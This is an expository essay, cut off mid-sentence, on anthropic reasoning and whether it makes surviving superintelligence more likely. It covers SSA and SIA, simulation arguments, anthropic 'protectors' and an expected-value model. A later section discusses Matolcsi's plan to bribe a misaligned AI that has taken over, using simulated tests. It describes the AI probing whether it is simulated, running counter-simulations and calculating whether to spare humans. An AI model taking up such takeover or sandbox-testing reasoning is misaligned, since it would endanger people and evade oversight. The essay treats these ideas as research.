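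Bostrom also considers Joe, the only person in the universe, who has built a quantum device with a one-in-ten chance of showing a zero. Any other digit sets off a machine that makes 10,000 clones of him. Under SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% sure of getting a zero. Bostrom says this doesn't break the rule that people should match their confidence to known chances, because Joe's knowledge of his place among all observers is extra information that the rule doesn't cover. Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow assumes the opposite. Joe's case is the closest to that of people awaiting superintelligence, if the outcome is still a matter of chance. Bostrom concedes that his answers about Adam, Eve and Joe are "deeply counterintuitive" and that SSA may need a narrower reference class to avoid them.

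Whole-timeline sampling has the same problem in reverse. Adam should resolve to have a child only if the deer *does* come, since the populous timeline would then be the one with lunch in it. Humanity could likewise improve its chances with superintelligence by promising to fill the galaxy if it survives. Under SSA the best promise would be to keep the population small. The probabilities for an early person who knows her date show the difference:

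| Sampling rule | 100 later people if saved | 9,900 later people if saved |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SSA, with everyone in the class | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| SSA, with only early people in the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole timelines | 0.67 | 0.99 |

A promise about birth rates in the distant future does not make alignment easier. The two rules under which such a promise does not change the probability also give the survival argument no support.

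### The case for SIA and its price

Under SIA, Adam's problem needs no special reply. Two people are in his situation whether or not the deer comes, so he should give the deer a one in 10,000 chance of coming and go hunting.

Another of Carlsmith's reasons to prefer SIA comes from a pair of cases that he adapts from Stuart Armstrong. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a fair coin. After an hour he kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails. A survivor who can't see her jacket should give red a probability of 10%, because one jacket in ten was red and she was equally likely to survive in either colour. In the second case, God creates only the people who would have survived, so heads produces one person in red and tails produces nine in blue. SIA still gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%, because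 the reference class no longer includes any victims. It is hard to see why it should matter so much whether the victims briefly existed, since the survivor knows she isn't one of them.

He also objects that SSA favours worlds with fewer people in the reference class. If a person's reference class would otherwise contain 100 billion people, SSA multiplies the odds that nobody else exists by 100 billion.

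The usual objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories of the universe. The first implies a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The theories are otherwise equally plausible, and a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a thousand to one, she would still prefer the second by a billion to one. Most people think nobody should be able to settle a question in cosmology so confidently without experiments.

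Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result but thinks we should consider accepting it. He doubts that rejecting SIA for SSA would make anyone less presumptuous. If the Earth lay at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and people elsewhere could tell that they weren't at the centre, SIA would give us no reason to favour one size of sphere over another, while SSA would strongly favour a smaller sphere, in which we make up a larger share of the observers. He also thinks that SSA's presumption is worse, because SSA can make us confident about how a fair coin will land before anyone has tossed it. Anyone who gives tails a probability of two thirds in the Sleeping Beauty problem will also find it hard to reject the philosopher's conclusion, because the same reasoning would make Beauty almost certain of tails if tails led to a trillion wakings instead of two.

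Carlsmith is less comfortable with how SIA handles infinite universes. SIA seems to imply certainty that the universe contains infinitely many observers with our evidence, and it then gives no clear way to compare one infinite universe with another. SSA has trouble with infinite universes too. Carlsmith also says that nobody should be certain of SIA, which limits how much anyone should rely on the philosopher's reasoning.

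The survival argument would still fail if we accepted the philosopher's reasoning. In her case, extra observers make the larger universe more probable because, for all she knows, she could be one of them. An early person can't be one of the 9,900 later people, because those people know that they live after superintelligence, just as people away from the centre of the sphere know where they are.

SIA may even count against survival. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so some step between lifeless matter and visible settlement of space must be very hard to pass. Carlsmith, drawing on work by Katja Grace, argues that SIA favours the view that the hard step comes after our stage of development.

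Suppose a region has 1,000 suitable planets. On one theory, a single planet reaches our stage and its civilisation survives. On the other, all 1,000 reach our stage and only one civilisation survives. Both theories predict one lasting civilisation, and each starts with a probability of one half. Under SIA the second becomes 1,000 times more likely than the first, because it has 1,000 times as many people in our position. The probability that our own civilisation survives is then

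(1/1,001) × 1 + (1,000/1,001) × (1/1,000) ≈ 0.002,

down from about 0.5. SIA favours universes with many people at our stage, whatever happens to them afterwards. Carlsmith is cautious about applying this to the real world, partly because of the trouble with infinity and partly because simulated people might outnumber everyone in the calculation.

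## Simulated histories run by a superintelligence

People who know they live after superintelligence don't help the survival argument, but people in an ancestor simulation might believe it is the early twenty-first century and nobody has built a superintelligence yet. If a saved civilisation ran many such simulations, its future would contain observers with the same evidence as people today. These are the observers that SIA counts, so this version of the argument has a better formal basis than the others.

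### Bostrom's three possibilities

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument starts by assuming that a sufficiently detailed simulated person would be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation could simulate enormous numbers of people using a small fraction of its resources. By Bostrom's estimates, which Carlsmith sets out, simulating all of human history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Even at the higher estimate, one such computer could simulate human history a million times every second.

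These figures rely on shortcuts, because simulating the universe in full detail would be infeasible. The program would leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and simulate distant stars only roughly. If somebody noticed a mistake, the operators could edit that person's brain.

Let *a* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach technological maturity, *b* the fraction of mature civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of those runs. The simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is then

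abN / (abN + 1).

If *a* and *b* are both one in 1,000 and N is a billion, abN is 1,000 and the share is 99.9%. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost no mature ones run ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated. He first suggested dividing our confidence about equally among the three. In 2008 he put the probability of the third at roughly 20%, and more recently he has declined to give a number.

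The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many early people as civilisations that don't. Carlsmith gives a case where this assumption leads to a badly wrong answer. One civilisation has ten early people and simulates them 1,000 times, while another has a billion early people and runs no simulations. The formula gives the share of people who are simulated as 500/501, but the true share is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed corrections in 2011.

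### Carlsmith's stronger version

Critics of Bostrom's argument point out that all our evidence about computers comes from our own world. If that world is a simulation, computers outside it might be quite different. Our evidence that the stars are real also seems at least as good as our estimates of what a planet-sized computer could do. Bostrom's argument therefore seems to rely on the weaker evidence while rejecting the stronger, since the stars in the simulations he describes would be fake.

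Carlsmith avoids these problems by dropping the claims about computers. His version only limits which beliefs a person can hold together. Suppose you wake in a white room and learn that God has put ten people in such rooms, nine of them simulated, and has given each a random number from one to ten. Yours is three. You should be 90% confident that you are simulated, because simulated and unsimulated people were equally likely to get a three.

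The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If someone gives a 20% probability to a world in which simulated people outnumber unsimulated people like her by 999,999 to one, she can give at most one in five million to being an unsimulated person in that world. The rest of the 20% has to go to being simulated. She could avoid this conclusion by deciding that such a world is very unlikely, but Carlsmith thinks it would be dogmatic to do so for that reason alone.

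The simulated people don't need to be exact copies. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a trusted government announces that it will run a billion simulations of the present, none of which will include exactly the books on your shelf. Your books don't show that you are unsimulated, because simulated people would have their own books and hear the same announcement. He suspects that the argument still works if the government promises to simulate only squid people, since another species could have simulated humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid. He finds this result counterintuitive and would like to reject it, but he hasn't found a reason to.

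A more philosophical objection is that simulated people can't have the same evidence as unsimulated people. On some views, a person's evidence is what they *know*, not how things appear to them. An unsimulated astronomer knows that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless, while an astronomer in a small, recent simulation only seems to know it. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) tentatively replies that if the general appearances make a simulation likely enough, even the unsimulated astronomer may no longer know how old the universe is.

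### Adding simulated people to the count

In the earlier example, 100 people live before superintelligence, and the saved and doomed histories each have a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose the saved civilisation also simulates 900 people who have the same evidence as the original 100.

Under SIA, each history's weight is its prior multiplied by the number of people in it who have that evidence:

saved: 0.5 × (100 + 900) = 500

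doomed: 0.5 × 100 = 50.

The probability of the saved history is 500/550, or about 0.91, which is the kind of result the survival argument needs. But the 900 simulated people account for 450 of the total weight of 550, so the probability of being simulated is about 0.82. The original people in the saved history account for only 50, the same as the people in the doomed history. For someone at base level, meaning someone who isn't simulated, the probability of being saved is therefore

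50 / (50 + 50) = 0.5.

The simulated people account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.91. The calculation makes it more likely that a superintelligence running simulations exists, but it doesn't make a good outcome more likely for a civilisation that doesn't yet have a superintelligence.

SSA gives a worse result, even if the reference class includes only people with our evidence. Each history keeps its probability of 0.5, which its members then share. An original person in the saved history gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in total, a simulated person gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a person in the doomed history gets 0.5. The probability of being saved, given that one is at base level, is

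0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

This is the Doomsday Argument again, with simulated people in place of later generations.

If the reference class also includes the 9,900 people who live after superintelligence and know it, all the probabilities connected with the saved history fall further:

| Probability | SIA | SSA, only people with our evidence | SSA, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history is the saved one | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
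| I am simulated | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| The history is the saved one, given that I am at base level | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

Carlsmith expects something like the last column if the citizens of a mature civilisation outnumber the people it simulates, because most people there could see that they live in an advanced age. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments* also holds that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning should resist Bostrom's conclusions.

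### The choice between the two figures

A theorem in Thomas's paper explains why these probabilities move together. If you assume you are unsimulated, you can calculate the expected number of simulated people for each unsimulated one. Thomas shows that your odds of being simulated must be at least that high. In his example, an unsimulated person thinks there is a 90% chance of no simulations and a 10% chance of 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is ten, so the odds of being simulated are at least ten to one.

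In the survival example, the ratio is nine if the history is saved and zero if it is doomed. Someone who gives base-level people an even chance of being saved has an expected ratio of 4.5. Odds of 4.5 to one correspond to a probability of 0.82, the same as under SIA. Someone who gives them only a 0.09 chance has an expected ratio of about 0.82, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45, the same as under SSA with the narrow class.

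Carlsmith thinks people are free to lower the chance they give to simulations when they assume they are unsimulated. He imagines a world where running simulations looks impossibly expensive, every human opposes it and an asteroid will probably kill everyone soon. Forecasters who assume they are unsimulated still see a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion billion simulations. Their expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated histories is therefore about a billion to one, which would make it almost certain that they are simulated. Carlsmith finds this a strange conclusion to draw from a world where simulations look so unlikely. He says the forecasters should instead reconsider their original estimate, which they made without thinking about the simulation argument.

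Neither response helps a defender of the survival argument much. If the base-level chance stays at 0.5, we are probably simulated, and reducing the probability that we are simulated lowers the base-level chance below 0.5.

The silence of the sky gives a similar result. In the earlier example with 1,000 planets, SIA favoured the theory on which all 1,000 reach our stage and only one civilisation survives, over the theory on which a single planet reaches our stage and survives. If the surviving civilisation in each theory simulates a million planets full of people at our stage, the totals become 1,001,000 and 1,000,001 planets, and SIA hardly distinguishes between the theories. But a person at base level must leave the simulated planets out of her count, so her chance of survival is still about 0.002.

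Carlsmith reports that Shulman and Xu argued in 2021 that SIA points to a powerful civilisation that devotes a lot of resources to simulating people at our stage. Carlsmith doubts that the reasoning would stop there, because a civilisation obsessed with simulating one particular moment of one person's life would produce even more observers with that person's evidence.

### Does the future's weight travel back?

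Turchin gives the simulation argument as a simple example of how future measure might "propagate" back in time. He says that if he survives in a world with an AI that is interested in humans, there will later be many copies of him who think they are living in the past.

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like the one in the example, half of them saved. They contain 100,000 original people and 450,000 simulated ones. If everyone bets that their history is a saved one, 500,000 of the 550,000 win. But half of the original people lose, just as they would if nobody ran simulations.

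The simulated people win because an aligned superintelligence already exists and is running their world. The simulation runs after superintelligence arrives, whatever year their calendars show. It doesn't have to influence the original early twenty-first century, and it makes nothing there more likely. So Turchin is right that a populous future can change what someone with our evidence should believe about who and when they are. But the numbers don't support his further hope that survival could make easy alignment more likely for people who really live before superintelligence.

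More simulations wouldn't help those people either. If the saved civilisation simulated 9,900 people instead of 900, SIA would raise the probability of the saved history from 0.91 to 0.99, but the chance of being saved at base level would stay at 0.5.

### Who would run them, and why

All these calculations assume that only saved civilisations run simulations. A misaligned superintelligence could also have reasons to run them. If it expected to meet rivals from other planets, it would want to know what they would probably value and how they would negotiate. Simulating the histories of many possible civilisations, including the humans or aliens who built each AI, would take few resources compared with travelling to meet them. Small events might affect which AI a civilisation ends up with, so the simulations might have to include ordinary people in considerable detail.

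An AI might also simulate dangerous periods of history to learn how often civilisations survive them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are we so good to simulate* thinks simulations for science and trade are likely. None of these purposes requires the AI to care about the people it simulates.

An aligned superintelligence, by contrast, might refuse to simulate our century. Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, asks how the builders of a simulated world could justify deceiving its inhabitants about their basic situation and letting children die of AIDS. The superintelligence could replace everyone who suffers with an unconscious imitation, but those imitations wouldn't count as observers. It might still run faithful simulations if the descendants of the original people valued them highly enough, perhaps as a memorial.

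Under SIA, the result depends on how many people each side simulates:

| People simulated in the saved history | People simulated in the doomed history | Chance of being simulated | Chance that the history is the saved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 900 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 9,900 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

Anyone who thinks misaligned superintelligences run more of these simulations should therefore take the same argument as evidence of disaster. The last column could take almost any value, because we know very little about the motives of either kind of superintelligence, and some saved civilisations might run extra simulations to bargain with a misaligned AI. The chance of being saved at base level is 0.5 in all four cases.

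A misaligned superintelligence might even kill every original human and then simulate humans for its own purposes, and humanity would still have survived by the definition used so far.

Perhaps nobody would bother to simulate us in large numbers. One side of the discussion under *Are we so good to simulate* argues that a civilisation with finite resources can do only a few of the astronomically many things that would each take few resources. The other side replies that a few simulations would be enough, because there is only one original history. In the survival example, a single simulation of the 100 early people would make the chance of being simulated one in three under SIA.

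Someone with a dull life may also doubt that anyone would want to simulate it. Carlsmith replies that simulated people could be numerous enough to outweigh this doubt. If a life like yours is a million times more likely for an unsimulated person than for a simulated one, but simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one, the odds that you are simulated are still 1,000 to one. Thomas adds that someone might simulate a whole world for the sake of its few interesting people and include everyone else.

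### What lies ahead in a simulation

Even someone convinced that a benevolent superintelligence is simulating her can't conclude that her history will continue, because the operators may only want to study the early twenty-first century. Thomas quotes an argument by Jenkins that simulations probably stop around the time their inhabitants become able to run simulations of their own, since nested simulations would use more and more computing power. Jenkins concludes that planning beyond that date is futile. Thomas calls this highly speculative but thinks the risk deserves attention. According to Carlsmith, Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) suggests that research into the question might itself prompt the operators to switch the simulation off.

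Let *q* be the probability that a simulated history continues past the arrival of superintelligence and goes well for the people in it. Under SIA, with simulations only in the saved history, the overall probability that *your* history goes well is

0.09 + 0.82q.

If the operators always stop before that point, *q* is zero and the probability is 0.09, far below the 0.5 you would have without any simulations. It returns to 0.5 only if *q* is 0.5. So adding a friendly superintelligence that simulates its past can make your own future look much worse, depending on what it does with its simulations. Under SSA with only people like us in the reference class, the probability is 0.05 + 0.45*q*, which is at most 0.5, when every simulated history goes well.

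An aligned superintelligence could be kinder than Jenkins supposes. When a simulation ended, it might move the inhabitants to a pleasant world and tell them the truth. That could take far less computing power than simulating the vast future that longtermists hope for. Carlsmith argues that such a future would need so much computing power that few simulated histories are likely to have one. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, thinks this strengthens the case for helping people in the short term. If a simulated history did have a vast future, its inhabitants could run simulations too. The argument would then apply inside it, and people like us would probably be in one of the nested simulations instead.

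Thomas says that Bostrom and Greene both think people who found themselves about to run huge numbers of simulations should become confident that they were simulated. He thinks this discovery may instead be evidence against being simulated. In his example, a base-level world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs another 100, and those run none. There are 10,101 worlds in all, but only 101 of them run simulations. People who don't yet know whether their world runs simulations have a 1 in 10,101 chance of being in the base-level world, and this rises to 1 in 101 once they find that it does.

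## Whether a superintelligence from elsewhere protects our history

The operators of a simulation might step in to prevent a disaster instead of switching the simulation off. An alien civilisation's superintelligence might do the same for a history that isn't simulated. This version of the argument needs evidence that such a protector exists.

In his 2024 post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi estimates that the nearest aliens expanding through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have taken over the Earth. A nearby alien protector would therefore have to be hiding. Survivors in other quantum branches can't physically reach this one, so they could help only if an AI here behaved differently because of what it expected them to do.

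### The anthropic angel

An "anthropic angel" is a hidden mechanism that protects people from death. The term comes from *Anthropically Blind* (King, 2023), which gives the examples of Superman sabotaging a dangerous collider and of something outside the universe that rewinds history. A superintelligence that secretly prevents human extinction would also be one.

King illustrates the idea with a short story by Yudkowsky (2009), *The Hero With A Thousand Chances*. A world has spent centuries fighting an enemy called the Dust, which returns in a new form after every defeat. Each time, the ruling council summons a hero from another world, who usually wins by an absurd coincidence. In one case, a hungry creature bit off the hero's finger and fell into lava. The council believes that a hidden "Counter-Force" protects its world. The latest hero concludes that the Counter-Force has never existed.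 He reasons that the Dust has destroyed many similar worlds, and that only the lucky ones still have people to remember what happened. He warns the council not to expect its luck to continue.

King thinks this is the wrong lesson. Someone who sees a coin land heads a thousand times should check whether it has two heads. The council's leader remembers at least 37 heroes. If each had an even chance of winning, the world would survive all 37 battles by luck alone about once in 137 billion attempts. Even someone who gave the Counter-Force a prior of one in a million should now think it about 137,000 times more likely than luck. They should also expect it to work next time, since each rescue is a reason to trust it more.

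One commenter on King's post objects that the hero and the leader have different evidence. The leader lived through the battles, but the council could only have summoned the hero to a world that had survived. If many worlds summon heroes, it isn't surprising that he arrived in one with a lucky past. King replies that worlds where fewer things had to go right would leave far more survivors, so the hero should still expect to be in one of those.

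A reader of the original story points out that worlds that defeated the Dust for good never needed another hero, so the council's world may be unlucky among those that survived. It would also be odd for a powerful protector to allow a long series of narrow escapes, because it could have removed the danger after the first.

### Ten close calls

Suppose humanity has survived ten close calls, each of which seemed to carry a 50% chance of extinction. The probability of surviving all ten by luck alone is 1/1,024, while a perfectly reliable protector would make survival certain. Ten escapes are therefore 1,024 times as likely with the protector as with luck alone. If the protector has a prior probability of one in a million and luck is the only alternative, the protector's probability rises to about one in 1,000. After twenty escapes, the two explanations would be about equally likely.

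But the close calls may have been less dangerous than they seemed. Perhaps each was really 99% safe, because crews double-check alarms, leaders hesitate and a launch requires several people to agree. Suppose this explanation has a prior of 0.1:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of ten escapes | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, with each call a 50% risk | about 0.9 | 0.001 | about 1% |
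| Each call was really 99% safe | 0.1 | 0.904 | about 99% |
| A protector | 0.000001 | 1 | about 1 in 91,000 |

The probability of luck falls by about 89 percentage points, and the probability of ordinary safety rises by nearly as much. The protector becomes about eleven times as likely, but its initial probability was tiny.

More escapes would hardly change this, because they are almost as likely under ordinary safety as under a protector. The two explanations would become equally likely only after about 1,150 close calls. If the close calls carried no risk at all, no number of them would make the two equally likely. The roulette player in *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same kind of inference after surviving, and this inference fits Thomas's conclusion about the historical record.

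The many Earths of *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* don't make a protector more likely either. If they make our survival unsurprising, the ten escapes are no longer evidence against luck, and the probability of a protector stays at one in a million.

How the escapes happened could be better evidence than how many there were. If ordinary safeguards explain them, investigators should usually be able to find the one that worked, and similar safeguards should work about as well when little is at stake. One commenter on King's post imagines a series of accidents at the Large Hadron Collider. If cleaners caused every accident, the obvious conclusion is that the cleaning company is incompetent. It would be much stranger if the accidents had unrelated causes but became more frequent as the machine approached a dangerous energy.

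The kind of rescue would matter too. King suggests that if an angel acted only at the moment of death, a gun might fire normally and the bullet bounce off its target. Suppose something happened that had a one-in-a-billion chance under ordinary safety, even allowing for fraud and error, and a one-in-ten chance if there were a protector. That event would turn odds of about 91,000 to 1 against the protector into about 1,100 to 1 in its favour. An officer distrusting a faulty alarm would be far weaker evidence, because people have ordinary reasons to distrust alarms.

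### Paying an AI to leave people alone

Matolcsi proposes a way for civilisations that succeed at alignment to protect those that fail. A successful civilisation would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool a young misaligned AI barely able to take over its world.

When such an AI took over a simulated world, the operators would watch what it did. If it left the humans alone and rewrote its own code to guarantee their freedom for at least a billion years, the operators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed people, or first tried to find out whether it was in a simulation, they would stop it and, at best, give it a server to run on.

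A misaligned AI that had just taken over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing which case it was in. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations, and suppose it simply wants as many planets as possible. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if the world is simulated. It should therefore spare them if

10*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/11.

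So the AI needs to think there is only about a 9% chance that it is in a simulation. If it later became certain that its world was real, the promise would already be part of its code.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) had already appealed to a future AI's self-interest, addressing it directly and giving it several practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. Matolcsi also hopes that a misaligned AI will read his post, because it is evidence that some humans would want to run the simulations and give the reward.

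He doesn't think the plan would make an AI takeover safe. An AI rushing to defeat its rivals might use weapons that kill billions of people, because it would value winning the universe more than ten planets. It might also dismiss the idea of simulators, or want something so terrible that no decent civilisation would provide it.

The AI could give up much more than one planet by leaving the Earth habitable, because doing so might delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that three galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year. If rival aliens are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could deprive the AI of up to one hundred-millionth of everything it could otherwise reach.

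Let *c* be the share of its universe that the AI gives up by sparing people, and let *p* be the share of branches in which humans build an aligned superintelligence. If all the universes are the same size and the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, each successful civilisation has to pay at least

*c*(1 − *p*) / *p*

of its own resources. With *c* at one hundred-millionth, the price rises quickly as success becomes rarer:

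| Branches that succeed | Share of resources each must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | almost everything |

### The argument over 2⁻⁷⁵

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks there may be far too few successful branches. In earlier comments that Matolcsi quotes, he points out that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of branches. As with the guess at a digit of π, the 20% may mostly reflect our ignorance of which outcome nearly all branches share.

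Soares imagines a world that succeeds only if 75 quantum coin tosses go its way. The successful share would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave away all their matter, they would struggle to secure a single star for each lost world. Soares later explained that the number marks the point at which a whole universe is no longer enough to secure one star, and that he hadn't meant it as an estimate.

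Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that such a tiny share was hard to reconcile with Soares's own career. Greenblatt supposes that Soares is 35 and that his work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A small quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether he was born, so a single event can change the outcome in about one branch in ten billion, far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt also considers a more recent event, a change in the weather that spares Soares an illness and gives him one more week of work, which would lower the risk by about one in ten trillion. Matolcsi argued that if Soares's efforts made less difference than this, he should buy mosquito nets to prevent malaria instead.

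Soares answered that people can have good reason to act even when physics has already determined the result, because they don't know the result and their choices help determine it. He agreed that 75 changes would very likely be enough to save a doomed world if they could start 50 years ago, since they could alter which people were born, but he doubted that they would be enough today. He thought it would almost certainly be too late by the time people could hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching.

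Greenblatt's argument makes 2⁻⁷⁵ look too pessimistic as an average over everything we don't know. But as he acknowledged, that average includes both worlds where Soares's work would help and worlds where it wouldn't. The higher average could come entirely from worlds where the outcome is close, while the other worlds have almost no successful branches.

Even if Greenblatt is right, the survivors may not have enough to offer the AI. If sparing people delays the AI by a year, the survivors' resources stop covering the delay when one branch in 100 million succeeds, which is like winning about 27 coin tosses in a row instead of 75. A share of one in ten billion is therefore too small, and Greenblatt acknowledged that it would be "rough from a trade perspective". Matolcsi made a similar concession about one in a billion.

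The number of successful civilisations grows if we include branches that separated from ours long ago, or even aliens. Matolcsi sees no reason to start counting branches from today instead of from 200 years ago. Greenblatt guesses that beings who evolved naturally might control half of all resources, and says that even one part in a thousand could be enough. Soares replies that more distant benefactors would have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. He compares the arrangement to an insurance pool with high premiums whose members tend to suffer the same disaster. If alignment is hard for everyone, many civilisations will need rescue and few will be able to provide it.

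### Who would pay, and for whom

A civilisation that survived might decide it had better uses for its planets than giving them up. Soares suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi answers that not everyone needs to agree, because people who remember being afraid for their families could give from their own share, as he intends to do.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Matolcsi's post, doubts that anyone can bind their future self in this way. A child might vow to spend all their adult wealth on comic books, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well honour a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of that wealth. He later weakened his own commitment, promising only to advocate the plan and help pay for it unless a serious new objection appeared.

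Matolcsi also thinks our willingness to pay is evidence that luckier civilisations will pay for us, so the decision is partly ours. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and says they would do the same if they were big and strong. The child may be sincere, but the rescue still depends on the firefighter.

Soares also doubted that the survivors could work out what to offer, since one misaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and they wouldn't know which kind had killed their counterparts in another branch. Matolcsi answers that they don't need to know, because they can simulate the development of many AIs and reward each with whatever it wants. An AI in a lost branch would then know that AIs with its goals appeared in the simulations about as often as in reality.

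Soares at first objected that these imagined AIs would be spread too thinly over possibilities that never occur in any real branch. He withdrew the objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi about a possible bet. One reason was that the simulators could wait until a real alien species was about to build a misaligned AI, then hide themselves and use that species as the test.

But Soares thinks this change makes the hiding unnecessary, because the aliens could introduce themselves to the AI and buy the humans from it. He expects "sale to local aliens" to be a more likely fate for humans than rescue by their counterparts in other branches. The buyers might be kind, but they might also want humans for purposes of their own. He therefore thinks people should expect such a future to be strange but not necessarily pleasant.

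Lucius Bushnaq suggests that a misaligned AI could try to undo the scheme by running its own simulations after it wins, so that its younger self would expect to be in one of those instead. It would have far more resources for this if misaligned AIs win in most branches. Matolcsi replies that running the simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. A simulation that offers no reward gives the young AI no reason to harm people, so the older AI would have to offer a larger reward than the humans do. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that only wants more planets would lose by giving up many to gain one.

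Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, think the number of simulations is a distraction. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in all branches would treat a million simulations that each bring it ten planets the same as one that brings it ten million. It would only need to predict accurately that the survivors would hand over the planets. Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an ideally rational AI, but still wants the simulations in case the first AI to take over falls short of that ideal.

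### Whether anyone should rely on protection

If a protector would save humanity whatever people did, human efforts to prevent extinction would be worth less. A one in 91,000 probability that such a protector exists reduces their value by only about a thousandth of one per cent. For someone who was 90% sure of being protected, the reduction would be 90%, but ten close calls are not a good reason to be that sure.

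Relying on the protector could also remove whatever has kept people safe. After the ten escapes, the chance of surviving another close call is about 98.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that such calls are 99% safe. If people abandoned their safeguards because they trusted an angel, their chance of surviving the next call could fall to about 50%.

Even if a protector exists, it might allow terrible things to happen. The hero in Yudkowsky's story observes that the Counter-Force wouldn't move a pebble to save a thousand children, because it acts only against the Dust. If all we knew about a protector was that it prevents extinction, we would have no reason to worry less about a war that killed half of humanity.

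Matolcsi's deal would change the value of alignment work in a different way. If a misaligned AI would spare people 30% of the time, an extra percentage point of success at alignment would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.7 points instead of one. But the AI would keep nearly everything beyond the Earth, so a person who cares mainly about a vast human future would still lose almost all of it after a takeover. Matolcsi accepts this and says that people should keep trying to prevent a takeover. Habryka describes the trade as a "potential multiplier on our success", because only people who succeed at alignment have anything to offer elsewhere.

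The deal could also fail because people were counting on it. If civilisations like ours relaxed because each expected the others to rescue it, the share that succeeded might fall from 10% to 1%. To cover a year's delay, each surviving civilisation would then have to give about 100 parts in 100 million of its resources, up from about 9. Matolcsi thinks people would readily give about 10 parts in 100 million, which would be enough at a 10% success rate but not at 1%.

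## From probability to expected value, and where double counting enters

Most of the arguments so far have been for assigning a higher probability to futures saved by an aligned superintelligence. Longtermists can give such futures most of the weight without changing any probabilities, because a future that never becomes safe probably won't last long and so holds little value.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, for ever. It has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and so on. These chances add up to four, so the expected value of the future is four times the value of one century. If the risk were one in 10,000 per century, the sum would be 9,999. Someone who gives the safer future a probability of only 10% should still expect it to supply

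0.1 × 9,999 / (0.1 × 9,999 + 0.9 × 4) ≈ 99.6%

of the total expected value. But its probability is still 10%.

### What it is worth to reduce the risk

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this model in *High risk, low reward* to work out the value of reducing the risk of extinction. If *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk in each, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

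Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to cut but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Reducing the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

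This is an awkward result for people who think both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Reducing the risk by one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. Thorstad also considers later centuries being more valuable, but even if value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth only 4.5*v*. If value doesn't grow, cutting a 20% risk by 10% in every future century is worth five ninths of *v*.

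The best way out for the pessimist, in Thorstad's view, is what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". On this hypothesis the risk is high now but will soon fall very low if humanity survives. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in each century afterwards. Surviving this century is now worth *v* + 9,999*v*, or 10,000*v*. A 10% cut raises the chance of surviving by two percentage points, so it is worth

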